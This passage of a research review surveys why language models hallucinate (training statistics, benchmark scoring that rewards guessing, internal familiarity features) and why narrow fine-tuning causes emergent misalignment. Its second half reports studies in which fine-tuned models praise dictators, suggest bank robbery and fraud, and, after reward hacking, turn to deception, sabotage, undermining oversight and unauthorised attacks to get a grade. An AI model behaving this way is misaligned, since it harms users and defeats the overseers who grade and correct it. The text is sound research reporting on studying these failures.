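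If 20 per cent of the mentions are one-offs, then, about 20 per cent of new cases will concern birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated model produces dates for those people too, and nearly all of them are wrong. Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer prompts and can abstain. With $N$ training examples, of which a share $s$ are facts that appear exactly once, they prove that with a probability of at least 99 per cent

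$$\text{err} \;\geq\; s - \frac{2}{\min|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $\min|E|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays it is 364. With a billion examples and $s = 0.2$, the floor is about 19 per cent, less $\delta$. With 10,000 examples the third term alone is about 0.9, and the formula gives no useful floor.

The theorem assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. It also assumes that each fact has only one wording, the training text is free of errors, and users ask the same mix of questions as the training text contains. Real systems break these last three assumptions, and the researchers expect this to raise the error rate. Calibration is the assumption that can change most, because developers keep training a model after pretraining, and the miscalibration $\delta$ is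 subtracted directly from the minimum error rate.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the relationship between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination. The relationship also fits the observation that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training data.

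Kalai and Vempala's statistical argument applies best to sentences like their example, about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If half of such posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should be wrong in about half the posts of this kind that it writes. The argument does not explain why models have so often made up citations, because a published paper is usually mentioned many times, on its authors' web pages, in indexes and in other papers' references. Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented references are not statistically necessary, and suggest that a network may lack the capacity to store every title. The argument also does not cover facts that follow from a rule, such as 572 being smaller than 120,523.

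### An exam with no penalty for guessing

Later training is supposed to remove these errors, but Kalai and colleagues think many survive because of how the field grades models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 60 per cent chance of being right therefore scores 0.6 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than abstaining.

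Suppose instead that an error costs 3 points. The same guess is now worth

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 3 = 0.6 - 1.2 = -0.6,$$

and the model should abstain. In general, if an error costs $L$ points, guessing pays only when the chance $p$ of being right satisfies

$$p > \frac{L}{1 + L}.$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, a 3-point penalty for wrong answers makes answering worthwhile only when the model is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. A 9-point penalty raises that threshold to 90 per cent. Researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

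OpenAI's figures for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show what accuracy alone leaves out. OpenAI reported the first three columns of numbers, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions if an error costs 1 | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | 99% |
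| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | 33% |

Although o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy, it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the other model. Using accuracy as a proxy for usefulness therefore ranks the less reliable model first in this comparison.

The arithmetic shows how to maximise a score, but not whether models guess for that reason. The 2026 paper has some evidence on this. Kalai and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a safeguard. With it, each model answered twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44 to 14 per cent of all questions but also lowered accuracy from 49 to 42 per cent, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the safeguard.

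The researchers then put the scoring rule in the prompt. When an error cost one point, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score without the safeguard from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Some of the guessing had therefore happened because the rule was unstated. But when the prompt set the break-even point at 75 per cent, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, worse than if they had never answered, because fewer than three-quarters of the answers they gave were right. Better incentives would help, but the models are also overconfident.

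The last column of the table takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and gives the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. On SimpleQA, o4-mini gave a wrong answer to 75 out of every 76 such questions, and GPT-5-thinking-mini to one in three. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, uses the same measure on its AA-Omniscience test and calls it the "hallucination rate".

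These rates leave out the questions a model gets right, so a model with a higher rate can still make fewer errors. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other 10 has a rate of 100 per cent and makes 10 errors. One that answers 20 correctly and guesses wrongly on 20 of the other 80 has a rate of 25 per cent and makes 20 errors. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer, and the two models in the table differ far more in this than in accuracy.

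### Recognising a name

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs an internal sign that it lacks the answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found one in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got everything wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time.

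Some features in the middle layers were active almost only on known things, and others almost only on unknown ones, across types such as players, films and songs. One of the "known" features was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". One of the "unknown" features was active on the made-up player "Wilson Brown", the made-up film "20 Angry Men" and a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

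The features also affect behaviour. The researchers asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown things. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined to answer almost every time, and when they removed it, the model declined far less often. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had otherwise declined to discuss. These changes were large, about twice the size of the activity they altered, and the effects were weaker in larger models.

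The researchers found the features in the base model, which had not yet had the chat training that encouraged it to decline such questions. Chat training therefore seems to have attached refusal to an existing recognition mechanism.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, because a circuit that produces "I don't have enough information" is on unless something suppresses it. A "known entity" feature suppresses it when the question is about a familiar person, such as Michael Jordan. The model declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, it answered quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

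The same thing can happen without interference. If a name is familiar but the model has no other facts about the person, the "known entity" feature may still switch off the refusal. The model then invents a plausible answer. Asking about a completely unknown name can therefore be safer than asking about a half-known one. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

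Other models can answer even when their internal activity distinguishes unfamiliar names from familiar ones. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested twelve models on 1,200 real Polish people and places and 240 invented ones. In all four model families, a simple classifier could use the network's internal activity to tell real names from invented ones before the model had written a word. Only one model, Gemma-4-12B, declined to answer any questions. Pushing its activity one way along a "familiarity" direction raised its refusals on well-known names from 24 to 100 per cent, and pushing it the other way cut refusals on unknown names from 73 per cent to zero. Qwen3-14B confidently answered questions about obscure names and was nearly always wrong.

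*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) looked for a feature inside Qwen3-1.7B that marks invented answers and found none. Inventing an answer looked like ordinary answering with the fact missing. Pushing the model along an internal direction away from refusal turned most of its refusals into invented answers but left its correct answers intact, so the direction controlled whether the model answered, not which facts it had stored. Qwen3-1.7B answers by default, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses by default. The two models differ greatly in size and training, and nobody has shown which arrangement is more common.

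### Questions that invite invention

Some questions draw out more inventions than others, even when the model has never met any of the names. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, think this depends on how a network stores a relation such as "is in the country of". Inside the network, a landmark is a long list of numbers $s$ and its country another list $o$. For some relations, one simple map

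$$\hat{o} = Ws + b$$

takes almost any landmark close to its country, with the same $W$ and $b$ each time. Such a map will also take in the numbers for a landmark that does not exist, and give back something that resembles a country. For a relation such as "is the chief executive of", no single map works well, and the model depends more on having stored each case.

To test this, Lu and colleagues built SyntHal, a set of 3,000 questions about made-up subjects, 200 for each of 15 relations. The right response is always to decline. They used real examples to measure how well one map fitted each relation, and compared this with how often four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters invented an answer, as one did when it placed the non-existent Tedoso Hall in the United States. The correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.84.

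The map also predicted what kind of wrong answer the models gave about real things. When it fitted a relation well, wrong answers were more often of the right type, such as a real country but the wrong one, while a poor fit went with more made-up names, such as a "Salomon Menuhin" as the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin. Among the questions they answered, models were also more accurate on relations that the map fitted well. A shared pattern helps a model answer correctly when it has the fact, but may also lead it to give a convincing substitute when it doesn't.

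This is the most direct evidence for the idea of a pattern extended too far, but it is only a correlation across 15 relations. The relations that one map fits may also be the ones with a few common answers, such as countries, which are easier to guess. Lu and colleagues found that the correlation held when they controlled for this, though they say their controls don't fully separate the two explanations. Nobody has yet altered the map inside a model to see whether the made-up answers stop.

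### A warning that comes too late

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the moment before a model writes its first word. They compared the score of the best word that would begin an answer with the score of the best word that would begin something like "I don't know":

$$\Delta(x) = z_{\text{answer}}(x) - z_{\text{abstain}}(x).$$

If $\Delta$ is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. The sign of $\Delta$ matched what the models then did 97.6 per cent of the time.

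The researchers tested ten models from five families on answerable and unanswerable questions. One kind of unanswerable question was a multi-step puzzle with one of its supporting documents removed. When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, $\Delta$ was higher for the answerable question about 81 per cent of the time, so the models carried information about which questions they could answer. Even so, $\Delta$ favoured answering on 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 per cent in the best model to 41 per cent in the worst.

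Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small part of each network, typically about 5 per cent of its components. The components that promote abstaining tend to act in later layers than those that promote answering, and are often too weak to reverse their effect. When the researchers made the abstaining components up to three times stronger, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from about 30 to 20 per cent, but the share of answerable questions they refused rose from 32 to about 42 per cent. Even a thousandfold increase did not eliminate the unsupported answers.

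They describe this as a failure of control rather than knowledge. That fits the unanswerable questions they tested, but most invented birthdays and citations are wrong answers to answerable questions, which they did not study.

### Misapplied concepts and wrong guesses

DeepSeek-V3's dates for Kalai's birthday don't fit Ilievski and colleagues' classification of hallucination as overgeneralisation, which would make every case an example of a concept applied too broadly. All three dates were possible birthdays, so the model had not misapplied the concept of a birthday, and supplying one missing fact would have corrected the error. The dates also changed from one attempt to the next, as guesses often do.

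Other errors are repeated every time. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. Kalai and colleagues point out that language models receive text in chunks, here "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly. The error came from how the first model counted, so supplying the answer for one word would not help it count the letters in another.

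One of Lu and colleagues' examples does look like a misapplied concept. Asked which company developed the "iISO flash shoe", a camera bracket that holds a flash, a model answered Nike. The model seems to have treated the bracket as footwear, much as Rescorla's young subject applied "clock" to a medallion on a dishwasher.

The safeguard that compares two answers catches guesses that vary, but a model that misreads "flash shoe" might answer Nike both times and pass.

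The overgeneralisation account is better at explaining why a model gives an answer at all than why it chooses a particular one. DeepSeek-V3 was told to reply only if it knew the answer, but it replied without knowing it, so it applied "know" too broadly. A similar error occurs when a "known entity" feature activates for a name that is familiar to the model, even though the model lacks facts about the entity. Familiar names and facts about them usually occur together in training, as cows and grass do in images.

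Models can also use a shortcut to decide when to decline a question. Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 of Kazei's 784 questions, all of them about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those 147 included a year. It declined none of the 153 obscure questions about earlier events, though it got about two-thirds of them wrong. The model had apparently learned to decline questions that sounded recent, which is a poor way to identify the questions it can't answer.

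But a model may also guess because training or selection for high test scores favoured guessing. In that case, it has correctly learned the rule its graders used. The experiment with stated penalties suggests that both causes operate, since the four models scored better when the prompt gave the scoring rule but were still overconfident.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several researchers and journalists have argued that hallucination is inevitable, but Kalai and colleagues offer a counterexample. A program would never hallucinate if it looked up a fixed list of questions in a database, passed sums to a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and Vempala also deny that the theorem in their earlier paper makes hallucination inevitable, despite the paper's title.

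The theorems allow for this through $\delta$. Suppose the training text always answers birthday questions with a date, and a model always says "I don't know". Its probabilities then differ as much as possible from those of the training text, so $\delta$ is 1 and the floor disappears. The theorems rule out only a model that matches its training text closely, has gaps in its knowledge of arbitrary facts, and makes no errors. Developers have no reason to preserve the close match to the training text once pretraining is over.

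No program can quickly solve every problem a user might pose, such as breaking a strong code, but any program can decline to try, so hard problems don't make false answers unavoidable. Searching the web fills many gaps in a model's knowledge, but some questions have no findable answer. A grader who gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing on those questions.

The database program is a weak reply in one respect, because nobody would want it as an assistant. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A general assistant that answers new questions will probably always make some errors, and its developers can choose how to balance fewer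 errors against more answers.

Current models are far from the best available tradeoff between giving wrong answers and refusing questions they could answer. GPT-5-thinking-mini left about half of the SimpleQA questions unanswered, yet its accuracy was only two points below that of o4-mini, which answered nearly all of them. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the components behind a model's decision to answer, and used it to make that decision instead. The classifier's decisions were correct 12 percentage points more often than those based on the sign of $\Delta$, and it cut refusals of answerable questions from 32 to 13 per cent.

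## Why does training on a narrow task change behaviour elsewhere?

Fine-tuning a model on examples about one subject can change its answers about unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a version of their work in 2026.

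Flawed code written for somebody who asked for working code is an example of bad programming, of letting a user down, and of what a malicious programmer would do. All three descriptions fit the training data, so the data don't determine which of them the model will extend to new cases.

### Six thousand coding tasks

The training set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each answered with vulnerable code. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Another AI model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excluded gibberish.

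The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions they had selected, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions they had preregistered.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI with a stricter grader and showed that it does not depend on training on code. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Training on wrong answers in any of the fields produced broad misalignment, and more of it than training on insecure code did. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car maintenance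 advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Training on subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than training on obviously wrong advice. The grading may partly explain this, since models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers, which the grader counted as incoherent.

The insecure code has a much less reliable effect on other models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters, training each twice. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large, became significantly misaligned both times. Training on bad advice can misalign smaller models. Wang and colleagues cite a result by Turner and colleagues in which models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time while remaining coherent.

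### What the controls rule out

When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same coding requests paired with secure answers, it did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the bad behaviour. Training on correct advice in the other fields did not cause it either.

In their best-known control, Betley and colleagues kept the flawed code but changed the request, so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a computer security course. Training on this version largely removed the broad misalignment, although the code was the same. The original model must therefore have learned something from how the answers related to the requests. Supplying flawed code for a security course is helpful, whereas giving it to a customer without mentioning the flaws is harmful.

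Much of the theory about emergent misalignment rests on this control, but later work has found limits to it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the classroom version still wrote insecure code about as often as the others. They also occasionally gave misaligned answers when their instructions included the sentence "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", while the original model gave none. So the legitimate purpose seems to have confined much of the bad behaviour to a certain context, without preventing all of it.

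Nadaf found no such contrast in Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open model. Versions trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for versions trained on the classroom code. This is only one model, and the insecure code has little effect on it to begin with, but it means the control's clearest result comes from much larger systems.

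Diluting the bad examples can also leave misalignment that ordinary test questions miss. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. DeepSeek-V3.1 appeared aligned on the standard questions whatever the mixture, but it gave misaligned answers when its instructions mentioned coding. It did so more often when the mixture contained a larger share of insecure code. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 followed the same pattern.

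Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning might wear away chat models' earlier safety training rather than teaching them anything new. Wang and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on wrong answers made it about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version, so the loss of safety training cannot be the whole explanation.

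Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions on a public website. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones also caused some. Bad intent or bad chemistry may be part of the explanation, but neither explains why the most upvoted answers had any effect.

### Old bird names and learned cheating

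Training on a narrow task can change behaviour elsewhere even when the data contains nothing harmful. In *Weird Generalization* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then said that the United States has 38 states, which was true between 1876 and 1889 (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, *The Persona Selection Model*, 2026). The bird names fit both a rule about birds and the rule "answer as somebody in the nineteenth century would", and the model's answer about the states follows the second rule.

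*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes an 81-question test for this side effect. Some questions are direct, such as what year it is, and others are indirect, such as where a person who falls seriously ill should go. The paper also bans seven keywords from the training data, including "Victorian" and "industrial revolution". The ban matters because the result would be unsurprising if the data mentioned the period openly.

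Fine-tuning on harmless-looking data can also produce misalignment. This happened with a dataset by Woodruff in which the assistant merely states unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

Researchers chose the bad examples in all these experiments, but reinforcement learning can supply them by accident when it rewards specification gaming. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. The model learned to cheat and also became more prone to deception and sabotage, which it had not been trained to do.

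How far the misconduct spreads seems to depend on the case. Wang and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on coding problems. It became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, but scored zero on their main test of misalignment. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Anthropic model on 80 tasks with rewards they knew it could exploit. In simulations, the model took seriously harmful actions to get a better grade, including unauthorised attacks that it never made before this training. But it appeared aligned when there was no clear grader to satisfy.

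The rule "get the grade by any means" describes this model better than general malice does, because a model that had simply become malicious would misbehave even without a grader. The rule covers actions far more harmful than any exploit in a coding task, but it applies only where there is a grade to get. It resembles the wrong goals of the game-playing agents more than the praise for dictators.

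### Why the broad rule is easier to learn

Examples of bad medical advice fit both the rule "give bad medical advice" and the broader rule "give bad advice". *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) examines why models trained on such examples learn something like the broader rule. Experts surveyed beforehand had failed to predict this outcome.

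In one set of experiments, a model trained only on bad medical advice gave such advice in response to about 60 per cent of medical questions, and gave misaligned answers to general questions about 40 per cent of the time. Mixing in good advice about other subjects did not work well as a remedy. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice, and with a smaller share it learned neither rule properly.

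The team obtained the narrow rule by adding a penalty. While the model trained on bad medical advice, they also ran it on questions from other fields and penalised it for departing from the original model there. They measured the departure by KL divergence, the same quantity that developers use to stop a chatbot from over-optimising its reward:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{medical}} + \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\text{other fields}}.$$

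The loss measures how badly the model predicts the training answers, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. With a heavy enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The network therefore has enough capacity to learn to give bad advice only about medicine, and is not forced to learn the broad rule.

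That left the team with two solutions to compare. Fine-tuning amounts to adding an adjustment to the original model, so they could shrink or stretch each adjustment and see how well the model fitted the medical data at each size. The broad solution reached a lower loss with a smaller adjustment, which is what they mean by calling it more efficient. To measure stability, they replaced an adjustment $w$ with

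$$w' = \sqrt{1 - \varepsilon^2}\; w + \varepsilon\, n,$$

where $n$ is random noise at right angles to $w$ and $\varepsilon$ sets how much of it to mix in. For the same amount of noise, the narrow solution's fit deteriorated more. When the team removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution, the model went back to the broad one.

A rule to give bad advice on every subject can fit a dataset of bad *medical* advice better than a rule to give bad advice only on medicine. One possible reason is that a model following the narrow rule has to recognise which questions are medical. Suppose the narrow and broad models both give the bad answer in the training set a probability of 0.8 when their rule applies. A question about jaw pain might be medical or dental, and the narrow model treats it as medical with a probability of only 0.95, so it gives the bad answer a probability of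 about $0.95 \times 0.8 = 0.76$. The loss is the negative logarithm of the bad answer's probability, which is 0.27 for the narrow model and 0.22 for the broad one. The difference is small, but every doubtful question adds to it, and a dataset with only medical questions never rewards the narrow model for giving good advice on other subjects.

The compression theory of Marty and colleagues, which favours the shorter of two rules that fit equally well, predicts the same thing. Zhang and colleagues also looked for a better solution by varying how the learning rate changed during training on bad financial advice, but none of the resulting models both fitted the data as well and was meaningfully better aligned.

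Efficiency explains why training finds the broad rule when a small adjustment to the model is enough to produce it. It doesn't explain why the same small adjustment produces bad medical advice, suggestions to rob a bank and admiration for dictators. That connection must come from what the model learned before fine-tuning.

### A character from the training text

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic think the easy adjustment is a change of character. To predict a novel or a forum thread, a language model has to infer who is speaking and what they would write next. By the end of pretraining, it can therefore write as many different characters, or "personas". Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is.

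Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, shows how this would work. Say the odds that the assistant is malicious rather than careful start at one to a million. A careful programmer leaves a serious flaw in one answer out of a thousand, and a malicious one in every second answer. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{malicious})}{P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{careful})} = \frac{0.5}{0.001} = 500,$$

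and after three of them the odds are 125 to one in favour of malice. If the user asked for flawed code, however, the careful programmer supplies it as readily as the malicious one. The ratio is 1 and the odds stay where they were. These numbers are invented, and gradient training is not exact Bayesian updating, but the calculation accounts for the classroom control without any change to the code. It also fits the bird names, which are far more likely to come from a nineteenth-century writer.

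The same reasoning applies to the odd result in The Decoder's headline. If the instructions strictly forbid cheating, a model's cheating is evidence of defiance as well as opportunism.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, the same tool used to find the "known entity" features, to separate the model's activity into 2.1 million features. They took the thousand features whose activity rose most after training on bad advice and strengthened each one in the original model to see which produced misalignment. Of the ten that had the strongest effect, the most powerful was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others were active on sarcasm, including long passages of joke advice.

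Strengthening the toxic feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Its activity also separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error. When only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, the feature was already more active, though the model still scored zero for misalignment.

OpenAI's o3-mini also became misaligned when it was trained with reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own answers and received only a score that was higher when they were wrong. Wang and colleagues ran this version because the bad answers used in fine-tuning came from a model instructed to be wrong, so fine-tuning might only have copied that model's whole manner. A single number carries very little information about character, so o3-mini was probably already capable of the broad behaviour. In its written reasoning, it sometimes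 referred to playing another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

Two studies of open models support the idea that the character comes from earlier training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features that behaved similarly in four models. Strengthening one of these features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with the features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

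Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same text twice, first describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and then as careful, so any difference in the network's activity had to come from the description. The differences for four unrelated subjects, including code, overlapped far more than expected by chance. When Nadaf blocked this shared part of the activity throughout fine-tuning on bad data, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking a random part of the same size had no effect.

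However, the blocked model did not learn the narrow bad behaviour either, so the experiment shows that fine-tuning used this part of the network, but not that this part is responsible only for spreading the behaviour from one subject to others.

Other evidence suggests that the model does more than take on a villainous persona. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features become less active in misaligned models, and that restoring certain ones brings the good behaviour back. Many of these features can do little to make the original model misaligned, so losing the assistant persona and gaining a villainous one appear to be partly separate changes. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with original models playing toxic characters. The fine-tuned models' answers clustered towards the top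 of the rating scale, while the role-players' answers kept more structure. If fine-tuning had only made the models play a toxic character, their answers should have kept that structure too.

### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a new character. They argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation, strongest on prompts that resemble the training data and weaker on those that don't. To measure resemblance, they recorded the original model's internal activity $a$ on a prompt and compared it with the average activity $\mu$ on the training prompts:

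$$\text{distance} = 1 - \frac{a \cdot \mu}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert \mu \rVert}.$$

The distance is zero when the two point the same way, and it can be calculated without the fine-tuned model. The researchers calculated it for 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. They then fine-tuned six open models on insecure code or bad advice, in 12 combinations of model and training data, and had another AI model score how evil the answers were. The correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 across the combinations, which means that answers tended to be less evil when the prompt was further from the training data. For the original models, the correlation was close to zero.

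This result is strong, partly because of the method. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which smooths out differences between individual prompts. The headline figures also use whichever layer of each network gave the best correlation, though other layers showed the same trend. For the three advice datasets, closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for an evil answer. That does not explain the result for insecure code, where closer prompts had no strong tendency to be more open-ended.

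Li and colleagues then changed the form of the data but kept the content. For example, they turned the sentence about liking out-of-tune recorder solos into a short program that returned it. Data in the form of advice resembles the test questions, and switching from advice to code cut the rate of misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. If the model responded only to what the examples reveal about the speaker's character, we would not expect so large a difference.

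They also tested the claim, from earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, that misaligned models share one internal direction. This direction is the difference between a model's average activity on two sets of answers. In the open model Olmo, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. After medical training, removing the model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing the direction from the insecure-code version raised it to 15.3 per cent.

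Their most direct challenge to the persona account is a comparison of fine-tuned models with models given an evil character in the prompt. The table gives the correlation between distance and evil for each.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Instructed to act evil | Shown eight evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
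| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

Li and colleagues conclude that distance matters for fine-tuning but shows no trend for characters set by a prompt. That is right on average, but it would be more accurate to call the trend consistent for fine-tuning and erratic for prompting. The prompted version of Olmo has as strong a correlation as the fine-tuned one, and the prompted version of Gemma has a strong correlation in the opposite direction.

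Distance did not predict how small changes to a question affected the fine-tuned models. Adding a few random characters or word fragments to the end of a question barely alters its meaning, yet it changed the models' evil scores by 50 points or more on a 100-point scale. A more flexible measure, a direction that the researchers fitted to the evil scores on other prompts, predicted these changes moderately well, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. The persona account does no better than distance, since a model playing a villain should not turn polite because of a stray word at the end of a question.

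### Longer answers

Some reported findings on emergent misalignment come from incidental features of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round made the model misaligned. About 40 examples of safe advice reversed this, and the model then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

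The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues shortened them to match, the model lost its immunity and became misaligned again in the later round. They also did not find the sudden internal shift that earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment.

Their title asks whether the phenomenon is robust at all, which goes further than their main experiment. Answer length explained the quick and lasting recovery but not the misalignment, which appeared in the first round, before the model had seen any safe answers, and remained after the correction. The result casts some doubt on other reports of easy recovery. For instance, Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred good examples were enough to realign GPT-4o, and it would help to know how long those examples were.

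### Can the accounts be combined?

Distance can help predict where misalignment appears, but it cannot explain why there is any. Wang and colleagues used the same coding requests for their secure and insecure datasets, so every test question is equally far from both if distance is measured from the training prompts, as Li and colleagues do. Yet only the insecure answers made the model misaligned. Something about the answers must therefore determine what spreads, which the persona account is meant to explain.

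Li and colleagues do rule out a complete change of character that applies equally everywhere, but Marks and colleagues' account doesn't require one. They propose that training shifts the weight between possible characters, and that shift could vary with context. A model could treat the insecure code it was trained on as evidence about how the assistant behaves around programmers, and to a lesser degree about how it behaves in general. This would fit the diluted models that looked aligned until someone mentioned coding. It would also fit the low overall rates of misaligned answers, since answering normally at least four times in five suggests only a partial change of character.

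The dispute over a single direction may be partly about what each team measured. The direction that Li and colleagues tested includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of answers, whereas the toxic persona feature is one component. Imagine that bad advice moves a model by 1 unit along a shared "villain" feature and 5 units along something peculiar to advice, while insecure code moves it by 1 unit along the villain feature and 5 along something peculiar to code. The cosine similarity of the two movements is

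$$\frac{1 \times 1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 5^2} \times \sqrt{1^2 + 5^2}} = \frac{1}{26} \approx 0.04,$$

so they look unrelated even though they have the villain in common. This would explain why removing one model's direction fails to cure another. It does not explain why removing it more than tripled the misalignment, which remains a real difficulty for anyone who believes in a common cause. The two teams also studied different models, and GPT-4o may be more uniform inside than Olmo.

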